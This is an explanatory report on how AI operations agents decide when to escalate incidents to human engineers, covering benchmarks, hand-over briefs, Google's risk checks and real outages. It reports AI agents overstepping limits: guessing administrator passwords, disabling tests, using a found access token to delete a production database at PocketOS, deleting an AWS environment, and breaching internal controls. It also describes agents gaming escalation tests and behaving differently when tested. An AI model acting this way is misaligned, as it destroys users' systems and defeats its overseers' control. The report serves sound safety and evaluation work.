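A model can also stop to ask a question without a fixed trigger. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

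In a sample of Claude's stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches in 35%, asked for missing credentials or access in 12%, and sought approval before acting in 11%. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories.

This is some evidence that the agent responds to difficulty, but Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A tendency to ask that helps in an interactive programming session could also be harmful during an incident. The programmer can often answer within seconds, so $H$ is small and a needless question does little harm. An on-call engineer may be asleep, and the service may be losing customers while the agent waits.

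The study also found that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Anthropic argues against requiring humans to approve every action because it expects this to cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

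Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in fewer approvals, but the argument is reasonable for routine actions. It is weaker for an incident at night, when nobody is watching who could step in. An owner can require approval for the few kinds of change that could do serious harm and let the agent make other changes within limits.

### Google's risk checks

The risk of a change often depends on when the agent makes it. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) gives the example of moving traffic away from a group of servers at Google. This may be low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk during a regional peak, when the remaining servers have little spare capacity. A fixed list of actions that need approval can't account for this difference.

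Google's agent for responding to alarms, AI Operator, cannot change the service directly. It sends each proposed change to a separate control program, which

1. works out the exact change and rehearses it without applying it,
2. confirms that the change addresses an open incident,
3. checks for other changes in progress, and
4. estimates the risk under present conditions.

If the agent asks to act alone and the risk is too high, the program requires an engineer to approve the request.

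Google grants authority in stages, from fully manual work (level 0) to an agent that manages a whole incident (level 4). At level 2, the agent can make a change after a human approves it. At level 3, it can act alone in specific, well-understood situations, but humans still handle novel ones that need several steps. An agent moves up only after sustained success on incidents for which engineers have verified the right answer. AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents. It escalates immediately if it cannot identify the root cause or the situation falls outside its safe limits.

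The risk check can stop a dangerous change even when the agent is confident in its diagnosis, and the escalation rule applies when the agent reports that it has no diagnosis. Neither will necessarily catch a repair that looks harmless but is based on a wrong diagnosis the agent is confident in. After a repair, AI Operator waits to see whether the alarm clears and finishes if it does. SREGym's results suggest that the diagnosis will have been wrong in some of these cases. Google later compares the agent's work with verified human responses, which could reveal such mistakes, but only after the service has run for a while with the fault still in it.

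### One ticket from ten agents at Kiro

At Kiro, several agents may notice the same failure. Before an agent files a ticket with the team that runs the failing system, it tries to create an entry in a shared record, which accepts a new entry only if none exists for that incident. If ten agents try at once, one succeeds and files the ticket, and the other nine find that another agent has already reported the problem.

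This works only if the agents recognise they are looking at the same incident. If two concurrent faults produce similar symptoms, a shared entry could hide the second one, and the engineer who could fix it would not be called. Agents that find an existing entry should therefore add their own evidence, especially anything that doesn't fit. The record also has to be kept outside the systems the agents watch, because it is most needed during a wide outage.

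Somarouthu's team also tries to avoid asking engineers the same question twice. The agent's operational rules are plain text that engineers write and review. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and adds it to every later session. Somarouthu admits the program that collects these corrections once accepted whatever text was pending. A wrong correction could make an agent confident when it would otherwise have asked for help, so each one needs human review before use.

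### Too many escalations at once

**Paging capacity** is the number of escalations the humans on call can handle in a given time. A monthly average is a poor measure of it, because outages produce bursts of escalations. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), a study of programs that share casework with human reviewers, sets a separate limit on each person's cases per period, such as a working day. On-call work needs a much shorter period, perhaps an hour.

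Suppose two engineers are on call and each needs 30 minutes per escalation, so together they can handle four an hour. They could easily handle ten escalations spread evenly over a day. But if a login service fails and the agents for 20 dependent services all call at once, the last two escalations will wait four and a half hours. A shared record like Kiro's could combine the 20 escalations into one, which an engineer could start on immediately.

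Not every burst has a single cause, and a queue changes the cost rule because $H$ includes delay. With the earlier figures, an escalation that waits an extra 270 minutes costs

$$H = \$200 + (270 + 20) \times \$40 = \$11{,}800$$

The threshold for acting alone then falls from 98% to about 76%. An agent that follows the rule will take more risks just as the outage becomes unusual and its estimate of $p$ becomes less reliable. Many agents may also decide to act alone at the same time and make conflicting repairs.

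The owner should therefore decide before an outage what agents may do when nobody is available. Agents could take approved actions that are easy to undo, such as pausing optional work. They could postpone riskier changes and keep collecting evidence through read-only operations. Urgent escalations should go first in the queue, ranked by how much loss a human could prevent per minute of work. The company should call in more engineers when the queue passes a set length.

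People may also make worse decisions as the outage goes on. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) models experts whose availability and accuracy change, for reasons such as workload and fatigue. In its most variable setting, an expert's accuracy can drift between 100% and random guessing. The experts are simulated and work on classification tasks, so the figures don't describe on-call engineers. But an owner who plans escalation around a constant $q$ is assuming that the fifteenth call of the night will get the same attention as the first, which is unlikely.

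### What to hand over

An engineer who takes over has to understand the incident quickly without repeating the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent escalates the payment incident at 2:41 a.m. because it has no way left to tell the remaining possible causes apart. A useful hand-over would contain the following.

| Part | Example | Why the engineer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Payment calls have been slow since 2:05, soon after a new release, with a link to each query | The engineer can check a claim without repeating the search |
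| Rejected hypotheses | Customer traffic is normal and the database answers quickly | Nobody has to test these again unless the evidence looks wrong |
| Changes made | The agent restarted one payment server at 2:20, and it was fast for 12 minutes | The brief recovery came from the restart |
| What remains unknown | There are no memory readings for the new release | The engineer won't mistake missing data for a healthy reading |
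| Confirmation that the agent has stopped | No change is in progress, and the agent lost write access at 2:41 | The agent won't undo or disrupt the engineer's repair |

The message should open with the decision the engineer has to make, such as whether to go back to the previous release. Kiro's Sunday-morning ticket included the effect on customers and the explanations the agent had ruled out, and the engineer could reply to it in one sentence. Related past incidents are also worth linking. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such links reduced mitigation effort.

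Google's AI Operator posts its whole investigation history so that the engineer doesn't have to start again. This is useful for checking details but can take a long time to read. Google also has a simpler tool that gives the engineer one credible lead and steps for verifying it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that this tool reduced the average time to mitigation by 10% in controlled comparisons. The best handover is probably a short brief accompanied by the full history.

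A brief can also mislead. In one of the coding tasks Kaddour and colleagues studied, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before it saw any solution. After reading a plausible but wrong solution, a reviewer running on the same model estimated 82%. An engineer reading a neat explanation at 3 a.m. may react similarly, so the hand-over should present the evidence for and against the agent's best guess side by side. It should also distinguish hypotheses the agent tested and rejected from those it never examined.

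When the agent hands over only a decision, the engineer needs more detail about the proposed change. Bilal and colleagues suggest a package that contains

- the change itself and the conditions that must hold before it begins,
- the checks that it has already passed,
- a plan for trying it on a small part of the system,
- the signs that should lead to a rollback, and the steps for doing so, and
- links to the supporting evidence.

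Nobody has tested whether this package improves decisions, and Bilal and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee a good approval.

The agent also has to stop acting. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as suspending the agent until a person, or another party with more authority, responds. This works when the agent needs a single decision and can then carry on. If it has handed over the whole incident, it should not make further changes unless the engineer asks it to, though it can usually continue with safe read-only checks.

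An agent may report that it has stopped while a helper agent is still working or a scheduled retry is about to run. A program outside the model should therefore cancel pending changes, remove write access and list anything half-finished, so the engineer can decide whether to complete or undo it. Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that pauses all agent actions in progress and blocks new ones.

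If the agent is suspended and the engineer sleeps through the call, nobody is working on the incident. The paging system should prompt the engineer to confirm that they have taken over, and call someone else if they don't respond within a few minutes.

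## How to test whether an agent escalates well

An agent can have sensible triggers and a good hand-over template and still call people too late or too often, so its owner needs to test how it escalates. SREGym can't test this, because it scores diagnosis and repair and has no human to call. An agent that recognised after five minutes that a fault was beyond it and wrote an excellent brief for an engineer would get no credit for the hand-over. If it then waited for an answer, it would time out. Clark and colleagues count every timed-out run as 1,800 seconds, the full limit, which is a reasonable way to make failed runs affect the average times. But an agent that spent the same half hour on useless repairs would get the same time.

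Buyers could easily overlook this gap. The maker of Devin Oncall has published SREGym results and also advertises that its agent "escalates to a human when needed", but a SREGym score is not evidence for that claim.

### What existing tests measure

No published benchmark for operations agents appears to score escalation. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 benchmarks, including its own, on points such as whether a test rechecks a repair after a restart, but not on escalation. Its own benchmark gives agents an hour to repair each of 20 faults in working applications, and an agent that asks for help instead of making the repair fails the task. The closest point in the comparison is whether a benchmark includes cases where the right response is to change nothing. ORCA-bench, a test of diagnosis, has 195 such cases among its 1,079 tasks.

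*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a program escalates, though the program is a trained decision policy rather than a language-model agent. The team injected 11 kinds of fault into a train-ticket application with 41 services. The program could choose one of 12 repairs, escalate, wait for more evidence or do nothing.

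| Method | Incidents resolved | Repairs that failed or did harm | Decisions escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Learned policy without a safety limit | 77.8% | 13.8% | 49.5% |
| The researchers' policy, fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| The researchers' policy, threshold that depends on workload and risk | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The policy that escalated most was not the safest, so a high escalation rate does not prove that an agent is cautious. However, the researchers counted an incident as resolved even if a human fixed it after the escalation. They also trained the policy on past decisions by simulated operators, and they did not reserve any types of fault for testing only.

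*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, a benchmark for coding agents that is the closest thing to a full escalation test. It uses 102 solvable programming repairs and disrupts the agent's working environment in one of twelve ways. Six of these disruptions are barriers that only outside help can remove, such as source files that the agent can read but not change. Two are temporary faults that clear on a retry. An agent will therefore fail some cases if it always escalates at the first error or never stops.

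For each barrier, the researchers wrote down in advance what evidence would establish it. For the locked files, the agent must have had an edit refused and then either checked who owns the files or failed to unlock them. A program finds the step at which the agent has this evidence and counts the agent's actions after it. The researchers tested eight models on the cases, with and without a tool for escalating to a human.

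| Result on the six barriers | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average step at which the evidence was sufficient | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average tool calls after that step | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of it | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that continued until they hit a limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after it | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The unsafe requests included guessing administrator passwords and disabling tests. Even without the tool, agents could end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified, so the lack of a way to stop doesn't explain why they kept going. But the tool's instructions said to use it for lasting problems in the environment, which describes the barriers almost exactly. The experiment shows that most of these models escalate more readily when told which cases to escalate, but in a novel incident they have to recognise such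 a case without a description.

### Choosing the incidents

An operations version could run in a live test system like SREGym's. Its designers would divide faults into families, such as disk faults, expired credentials and retry storms. They would keep some families out of the agent's runbooks, memory and any further training, and out of the incidents used to set its thresholds.

Incident records contain many near-duplicates, so holding out single incidents is not enough. A held-out disk failure may differ from one in the runbook only in the machine's name. Bilal and colleagues recommend splitting incidents by date and checking the two sets for overlap. Holding out a whole family, such as all disk failures, is stricter because the agent has no disk failure in the records to copy from. This split can't remove what the underlying model learned from public text, so the held-out incidents are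 new only relative to the owner's records. Rotating the held-out families makes the result depend less on which ones the designers chose.

The test also needs incidents that an agent should handle alone, or calling a human every time would be the best strategy.

| Incident | Right response | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A known fault in a new service | Repair it | Escalating anything with an unfamiliar name |
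| A disturbance that ends by itself | Wait and check again | Calling someone at the first error |
| An alarm with no fault behind it | Change nothing | Inventing a cause |
| A fault from a held-out family | Repair it, or escalate before doing harm | Forcing it into a familiar diagnosis |
| Two interacting faults with different owners | Bring in both owners | Repairing one half and closing the incident |
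| An intrusion that looks like a breakdown | Call security and leave the affected machines alone | Restarting a machine that holds evidence |
| A full quota at a supplier | Reduce load and ask someone to request more | Searching the service for a fault it doesn't have |

Bilal and colleagues suggest another kind of case, which leaves out one type of telemetry needed for the diagnosis. In the payment incident, testers could delete the memory readings for the new release. If the agent escalates when the readings are missing and repairs the fault when they are present, it is responding to the evidence and not just to how alarming the incident looks.

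Someone also has to decide which incidents should have gone to a human. The agent's permissions determine this for the intrusion and the quota. For most other incidents, the answer depends on what the agent would have achieved alone, which testers can estimate by running the same incident several times with escalation switched off. If the agent repairs the service safely in nine runs out of ten, testers can use the cost rule to determine whether a call would have been needless.

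These runs need a strict check because an alarm can clear while the fault remains. After the repair, Fu and colleagues keep customer traffic running, restart the affected service or repeat whatever triggered the fault, and confirm that protected data is intact.

### Running each incident

Testers run every incident under several budgets, such as 15, 30 and 60 tool calls. An agent that escalates the same incident at calls 14, 29 and 59 is reacting to the limit rather than the incident, which testers would miss with a single budget. The smallest budget should still allow enough calls for ordinary repairs, or the agent will have to escalate incidents it could have handled.

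An agent can escalate at any step, even before its first query, so a test must provide a response whenever it does. In a second ImpasseBench experiment, a script played the human by removing the barrier, and the agent then continued with its remaining steps. The experiment tested Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that seldom escalated. Adding a monitor that alerted the model when its evidence matched the pattern of a barrier raised the share of runs that escalated from 16.3% to 42.5%, and completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Without the script, the test would have recorded the additional escalations but not the additional repairs.

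Engineers have to test the quality of the agent's brief, because a script can't judge it. One group should take over with the brief, working on saved copies of the system exactly as the agent left it. Another group of similar experience should start the same incident from the alarm alone. If both groups take equally long, the agent's investigation saved the engineers no time, and customers waited while it ran.

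### What to measure

A missed escalation is a case the agent kept although it should have gone to a human, and a needless escalation is a case it would have handled correctly. Each needs its own rate:

$$\text{missed rate} = \frac{\text{cases wrongly kept}}{\text{all cases that needed a human}}$$

$$\text{needless rate} = \frac{\text{cases needlessly sent}}{\text{all cases the agent would have handled}}$$

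An agent with a low needless rate in a test can still make mostly needless calls in real use, where fewer incidents may need a human. Suppose an agent escalates every incident that needs a human and 5% of those that don't. In a test where 500 of 1,000 incidents need a human, 25 of its 525 calls are needless, or about 5%. If only 20 of 1,000 real incidents need one, 49 of its 69 calls are needless, or 71%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the same effect in any system that flags rare events. Testers should therefore recalculate the workload using the mix of incidents the owner expects.

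**Time to escalate** should be measured both from the alarm and from when there was enough evidence to escalate. The first measurement shows the owner how long customers waited. The second helps distinguish a slow investigation from a slow decision. In ImpasseBench, agents usually had the evidence early and were slow to act on it. The calculation must include cases where the agent never escalated, or an agent could improve its average by escalating only the easy ones.

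**Damage before escalation** includes failed customer requests, lost data and destroyed evidence. Testers should run the incident with no agent to measure the damage the fault causes by itself, then subtract it. They should also count dangerous attempts that happened to do no harm. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for long-running operations agents, uses system records to count changes outside the affected part of the system and attempts at forbidden operations. Bilal and colleagues advise against averaging such violations with accuracy, because a good diagnosis can't compensate for reading customers' passwords.

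**The time a human needs** is measured from the call until the service has recovered, including any time spent undoing the agent's changes. Having a language model rate the written brief is cheaper than timing engineers, but the rating may be biased. GPT-5.6 Terra judged that 74.1% of 3,149 ImpasseBench tickets gave the recipient enough information to act. Nearly all named the barrier and the help required, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done. The ticket writers' identities were hidden from Terra, but it still rated its own tickets highest, judging 92.1% of them sufficient. Terra may write the best tickets, or its ratings may favor its own style. Timing the engineers would help determine which explanation is right.

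### Why the higher repair rate can mislead

Suppose two invented agents face the same 100 incidents. Either agent could repair 80 of them, and the other 20 need a human. If an agent calls an engineer promptly, the engineer takes 40 minutes. If it fails to escalate when it should, it works until its 30-minute limit, and the engineer then needs 70 minutes because the agent's changes get in the way.

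| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired alone, 10 minutes each | 80 | 70 |
| Escalated after 10 minutes, 50 minutes in all | 5 | 28 |
| Of which needless | 0 | 10 |
| Missed escalations, 100 minutes in all | 15 | 2 |
| Missed rate | 75% | 10% |
| Needless rate | 0% | 12.5% |
| Total outage | 2,550 minutes | 2,300 minutes |

Agent B is the better one to deploy, although agent A would rank first on a benchmark that scores only repairs. Agent B's customers lose 250 fewer minutes, which saves $10,000 at $40 a minute, while its ten extra calls cost $2,000 in engineers' time. The table leaves out lasting damage. Including it would probably increase agent B's advantage, because agent A spends longer making changes in incidents it doesn't understand.

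The result depends on the engineers. If $H$ is the time they need after a timely call, and a missed escalation still adds 30 minutes to it, the total outages are

$$A = 1{,}750 + 20H, \qquad B = 1{,}100 + 30H$$

Agent A's customers have the shorter total outage when $H$ exceeds 65 minutes. With the cost of the calls included, the two agents break even at 60 minutes. A company with slow or scarce engineers might therefore choose agent A after all, and it can't decide from a published ranking alone.

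### Ways to game the score

An agent that escalates every incident has a missed rate of zero. It could also score well on safe repairs if it got credit for the human's work. In a test on live databases that Fu and colleagues cite, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%, so with that credit, a program that only called the administrator could have beaten every automated system.

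Bilal and colleagues propose a score that gives no credit for a blanket policy:

$$\text{StopScore} = \Pr(\text{stop} \mid \text{evidence insufficient}) - \Pr(\text{stop} \mid \text{evidence sufficient})$$

The score is the agent's stop rate in cases with insufficient evidence minus its stop rate in cases with enough, so an agent that always stops and one that never stops both score 0. In the paper's illustration, an agent stops in 42 of 50 cases with insufficient evidence and 6 of 50 with enough, which gives 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72. An agent that stopped in 36 and 0 cases would get the same score, so a tester has to report both rates. A test of escalation should divide cases by whether they need a human, because an agent with conclusive evidence of an intrusion should still call security.

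Testers can also compare agents at the same escalation rate, as Dai and colleagues did at about 34%, so that an agent gains no advantage by calling a human more often.

An agent can also game the test more subtly by treating the transfer as the end of the job. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system can appear more accurate by attempting only easy incidents or passing unresolved work to operators, and they ask for counts of both attempted and eligible cases. An agent may also stop too soon after the transfer without trying to cheat. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes eight failures in which general-purpose agents transferred a case to a human and then skipped closing steps that the task still required. An operations agent could similarly page an engineer and leave a scheduled restart in place. The test should keep the incident open until the service recovers, check for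 unfinished changes, and sometimes have the simulated engineer not answer.

When an agent makes such a mistake once, testers can use ProbeAgent's method to help determine whether it is a habit. They build three or more new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting, and count the mistake as a habit if it recurs in at least two-thirds of them. For the forgotten restart, testers could repeat the hand-over with a different service and a different pending change.

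An agent might also behave more carefully because it recognises that it is being tested. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one test and one real case, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. They remove obvious signs of a test from their instructions, but only a comparison with real incidents can show whether the agent calls for help as readily outside the test.

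### From replay to controlled deployment

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence from E0 (an untested design) to E4 (a controlled comparison of outcomes in production). The table applies their grades to escalation.

| Grade | Setting | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Design only | How escalation is meant to work | Whether it works |
| E1 | Constructed data, or faults injected into a test system | With live faults, damage before the call and what happens without one | How often such incidents occur in reality |
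| E2 | Replay of real incidents | Whether the agent would call, given real faults and untidy telemetry | What its repairs would have done |
| E3 | Shadow running, a user study or use in production | When it would call during live incidents, and whether engineers use its briefs | Whether the service recovers sooner |
| E4 | Controlled comparison in production | Recovery times and harm | Much about rare incidents, unless it runs for a long time |

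Replaying real incidents gets a higher grade than fault injection because the incidents are realistic, but fault injection is better for measuring whether the agent's actions do harm. A recording doesn't change when the agent restarts something, so only a live test system can show that the restart made the outage worse. An owner needs both tests before trusting the agent with real incidents.

In **shadow running**, the agent investigates live incidents without being able to change anything, while engineers respond as usual. It records when it would have called someone, and whom. The engineers' work can distort the results. Once they repair the service, the agent sees a recovery and may decide no call was necessary. If it can read their chat, it may repeat their diagnosis. Needless escalations are also hard to count, because nobody learns whether the agent would have resolved the incident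 alone.

A controlled deployment could compare the agent with an engineer by randomly assigning eligible incidents to one or the other as first responder. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a few repairs that are common, reversible and easy to check. The results would apply only to those repairs, so they wouldn't justify letting the agent keep a novel incident that needs a different one.

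### Telemetry from after the alarm

Replay also has a weakness that Zhao and colleagues describe as retaining hindsight, because the recording of an incident includes what happened after the alarm. In the payment case, the change log would show the engineers returning to the previous release, and the memory readings would fall a few minutes later. An agent that searched the whole recording could infer the cause from the repair, using records that did not exist when the alarm went off.

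This is a form of **leakage**, in which a test gives away information that the agent would not have in real use. Leakage can distort escalation scores even when it doesn't reveal the cause. If the recording ends when the incident ended, its length indicates how hard the incident was, so the agent can escalate the long ones. If the ticket shows that engineers later reassigned it to the network team, the agent can see whom to call.

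The remedy is to give the replay a clock. When the agent makes a query at simulated time $t$, the system returns only the records that had arrived by then:

$$\text{visible}(t) = \{r : \text{arrival time of } r \le t\}$$

The arrival time matters because a log line written at 2:20 may not have reached the log store until 2:35. The agent should also get runbooks, service maps and tickets as they existed at time $t$, since engineers often rewrite a ticket's title and severity once they know the cause. The recording should continue well past the recovery so that the agent can't infer the recovery time from the recording's length.

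Testers can check an existing replay by running the agent with and without the clock. If the agent scores much lower with the clock, it probably relied on hindsight. Live fault injection avoids this problem because later telemetry doesn't exist yet when the agent makes its queries. The agent could still find the testers' files, though, if they leave them within reach.

### How many incidents are enough

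A test with no missed escalations can still leave a lot of doubt. If the true missed rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent incidents that need a human is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent incidents, no misses | Highest compatible missed rate |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 39 | 7.4% |
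| 100 | 3.0% |

SREGym has 13 new problems. Even if all of them needed a human and an agent escalated every one, the agent might still miss up to one in five such incidents in real use. Counting the three runs of each problem as separate incidents would wrongly lower that limit to 7.4%, because runs of the same problem tend to end the same way. Bilal and colleagues recommend grouping repeated runs by incident when calculating the margin of error.

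A hundred incidents from five held-out families may show a good deal about how the agent handles those families, but they provide only five examples for judging how it will handle new ones. Even if the agent missed nothing in any of the five, it could still miss something in as many as 45% of new families. Adding families is therefore better than adding variations of the same fault.

Real novel incidents accumulate slowly. The Microsoft email service had 163 incidents with a new category of cause in a year. At that rate, collecting 100 would take more than seven months, and some of those would not need a human. The agent's model would probably change in the meantime. The agent's owner can save the incidents and replay them on each new version, as long as nobody has used them to tune the agent.

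## Should an agent be the first to respond?

When an alarm goes off, a company has to send it first to either an agent or an engineer. In August 2026, two engineers published opposing views on whether the agent should come first. They disagree mainly about what happens when the agent can't handle an incident.

### The case for sending every alarm to an agent

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should take every alarm and page a human only for something "genuinely novel". He is building a company, Polylane, on this premise, so he has a financial interest in persuading people.

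Tane argues that because waking an engineer is disruptive, teams set their alarms to ignore weak signs of trouble, such as a queue slightly longer than usual for that day of the week. Some of those signs precede outages. An agent could investigate all of them, so a team could run thousands of checks where it now runs fifty. Tane adds that agents now write most new code, so the time people take to work out what broke limits how fast a team can release software.

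In his scheme, the agent closes false alarms and records its reasons. It investigates real alarms by pursuing several hypotheses at once, then fixes the problem automatically or opens a **pull request**, a proposed code change that a human accepts or rejects. If it can't find a fix, it pages an engineer with the evidence it has gathered. The agent also checks each code change before release for ways it could harm the running service.

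A pull request at 3 a.m. still needs someone awake to approve it, so engineers will sleep through only the incidents that the agent fixes automatically or that can wait until morning. Tane also says that the only valid output of an investigation is a "diff", an exact change to the code. That would be wrong for several failures described earlier, because a retry storm may require turning customers away, a full quota requires a call to the supplier, and an intrusion may require leaving the machine alone. An agent that must end every investigation with a code change will probably propose some bad changes.

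More checks also give the agent more chances to make mistakes. If the checks raise 1,000 issues a day and the agent wrongly pages someone for 1% of them, engineers get ten needless pages a day. The agent will close most of the rest, and nobody is likely to read its reasons, so a real fault it dismisses could go unnoticed.

As a cautious first step, Tane suggests that a team pick its noisiest alarm, give an agent read access, and have it post its conclusion before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often the engineers reached a conclusion the agent had not. This trial is safe, but it favours the agent. An alarm that everyone ignores is usually false, so an agent that always dismissed it would do well. Engineers who read the agent's conclusion first may also adopt it. A fairer trial would hide the agent's answer until the engineer had written down their own.

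### Hochstein's reply

Lorin Hochstein replied the same month in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, on the blog Surfing Complexity. He expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and agents to fix many of their incidents, but he worries about complex incidents that the agents can't fix. Tane assumes that the agent will page a human in those cases. Hochstein fears that it will try a repair, make things worse and try again, and that humans will join only after several failures. They would then have to understand a fault that was too hard for the agents, along with everything the agents had done since. He can even imagine engineers fighting agents that keep making changes.

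Hochstein treats operations as a control problem, in which a controller acts to keep a system healthy. According to Ashby's law, a controller has to be more complex to handle more states of the system. The complexity that lets an agent deal with many kinds of incident also makes the agent hard to understand when something goes wrong. Hochstein says the unexpected behaviour of complex control systems played a part in the crash of Air France Flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

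Hochstein doesn't expect better models to solve this, because he thinks their behaviour will become more complex without becoming more human. His example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal controls. People would consider a colleague who did that unreasonable. The attack shows that agents can do harmful things their owners don't expect, but it is weak evidence of how often an operations agent with narrow permissions would do so. Hochstein is making a forecast, and he doesn't cite an outage that happened this way.

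His scenario also requires write access, because an agent that only investigates can't add failed repairs to the original fault. Much of the disagreement is therefore about letting agents *repair* first, and a team could accept Tane's argument for investigation but reject it for repairs.

### Outages at Amazon

Reported outages involving AI tools partly test Hochstein's forecast, although most of the tools were coding assistants. In the best-known case, the AWS interruption of December 2025, Kiro deleted and rebuilt a service's environment. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper reported that the tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that AWS did not require peer review of their changes until afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused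 by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who said engineers had "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention" and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blames a role configured with the wrong permissions and says no customers contacted it about the interruption. It calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted; the Financial Times reported 13 hours. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

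These accounts differ more about blame than about what happened. The permissions allowed the deletion, and a person with the same role could have done it too. But Amazon's account doesn't establish whether an engineer would have chosen to delete a live environment to fix a problem.

The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", but an AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so a second event seems to have happened.

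A larger dispute followed in March. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained of problems during an outage early that month. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* covers the changes Amazon reportedly made in response. The table compares the press reports with Amazon's own account.

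| Question | Press reports | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| How large a part did AI play? | An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the line before the meeting (Roytburg) | Only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Did Amazon add new approvals? | Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (The Decoder) | It did not introduce new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools |
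| Was the meeting unusual? | It was a mandatory "deep dive" into the outages (Fortune) | It was a routine weekly review |

Amazon says the one incident involving an AI tool happened after an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In the same post, it says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. Both the bad advice and the weak safeguard could be root causes. The newspaper's evidence includes two versions of an internal document, but the line deleted between them does not show how many incidents AI contributed to. Amazon sells AI tools, so it has a reason to defend them.

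The wiki incident complicates both sides of the argument. A person was in charge and the AI tool only gave advice, but the outage still happened. Keeping a human as first responder doesn't help much if the human acts on an agent's wrong answer without checking it.

### The deletion at PocketOS

The closest reported case to Hochstein's scenario happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. It involved Cursor, a coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most details come from the company's founder, Jer Crane, and press accounts differ on some of them. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to delete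 a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, that held the live database and its backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

As in Hochstein's scenario, the agent ran into an obstacle, attempted a repair nobody had asked for, and made things far worse. But it was a coding agent, and it made one disastrous change rather than a series of failed repairs, so nobody had time to stop it.

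### Most incidents are routine

Tane's plan depends on four assumptions: that most incidents are routine, that the agent recognises the exceptions, that failed repairs can be undone, and that humans can still take over. The first has the most support. At the Microsoft email service, about three-quarters of a year's incidents had a type of cause that engineers had seen before.

Anthropic describes an arrangement much like the one Tane wants. For several months, Claude has been the first responder when the company's continuous integration system, which tests code changes before they join the main code, breaks down. Claude starts each investigation by reading a log of lessons from past incidents, and helper agents check different sources in parallel. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. The most common fix is a pull request that an engineer reviews and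 merges. Anthropic, which sells Claude, doesn't compare this response time with that of engineers working alone, and it acknowledges that Claude is not always right the first time.

A failure in this system mostly delays Anthropic's own programmers, so a wrong first analysis does less harm than it would in a payment service. Routine incidents can also be serious. At Salesforce, repeated incidents were about as severe as new ones.

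A bigger difficulty is sorting routine incidents from novel ones before anyone knows the cause. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that calls the engineer if errors stay above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment window, and otherwise makes a note in the log. The deployment exception avoids false alarms while new software is going live. But that is also when a bad release is most likely to cause errors, so the rule could leave the engineer asleep during a serious incident.

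### Agents recognise what they can't handle

This premise is much weaker. The PocketOS agent's problem with its credentials was an ordinary reason to stop and ask. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that when Crane's team questioned the agent afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed, and that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. This answer shows that the model could state the right rule when asked, but it is not a reliable record of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything. Applying the rule during the task is harder than stating it afterwards, and agents' confidence is a poor guide on unfamiliar cases.

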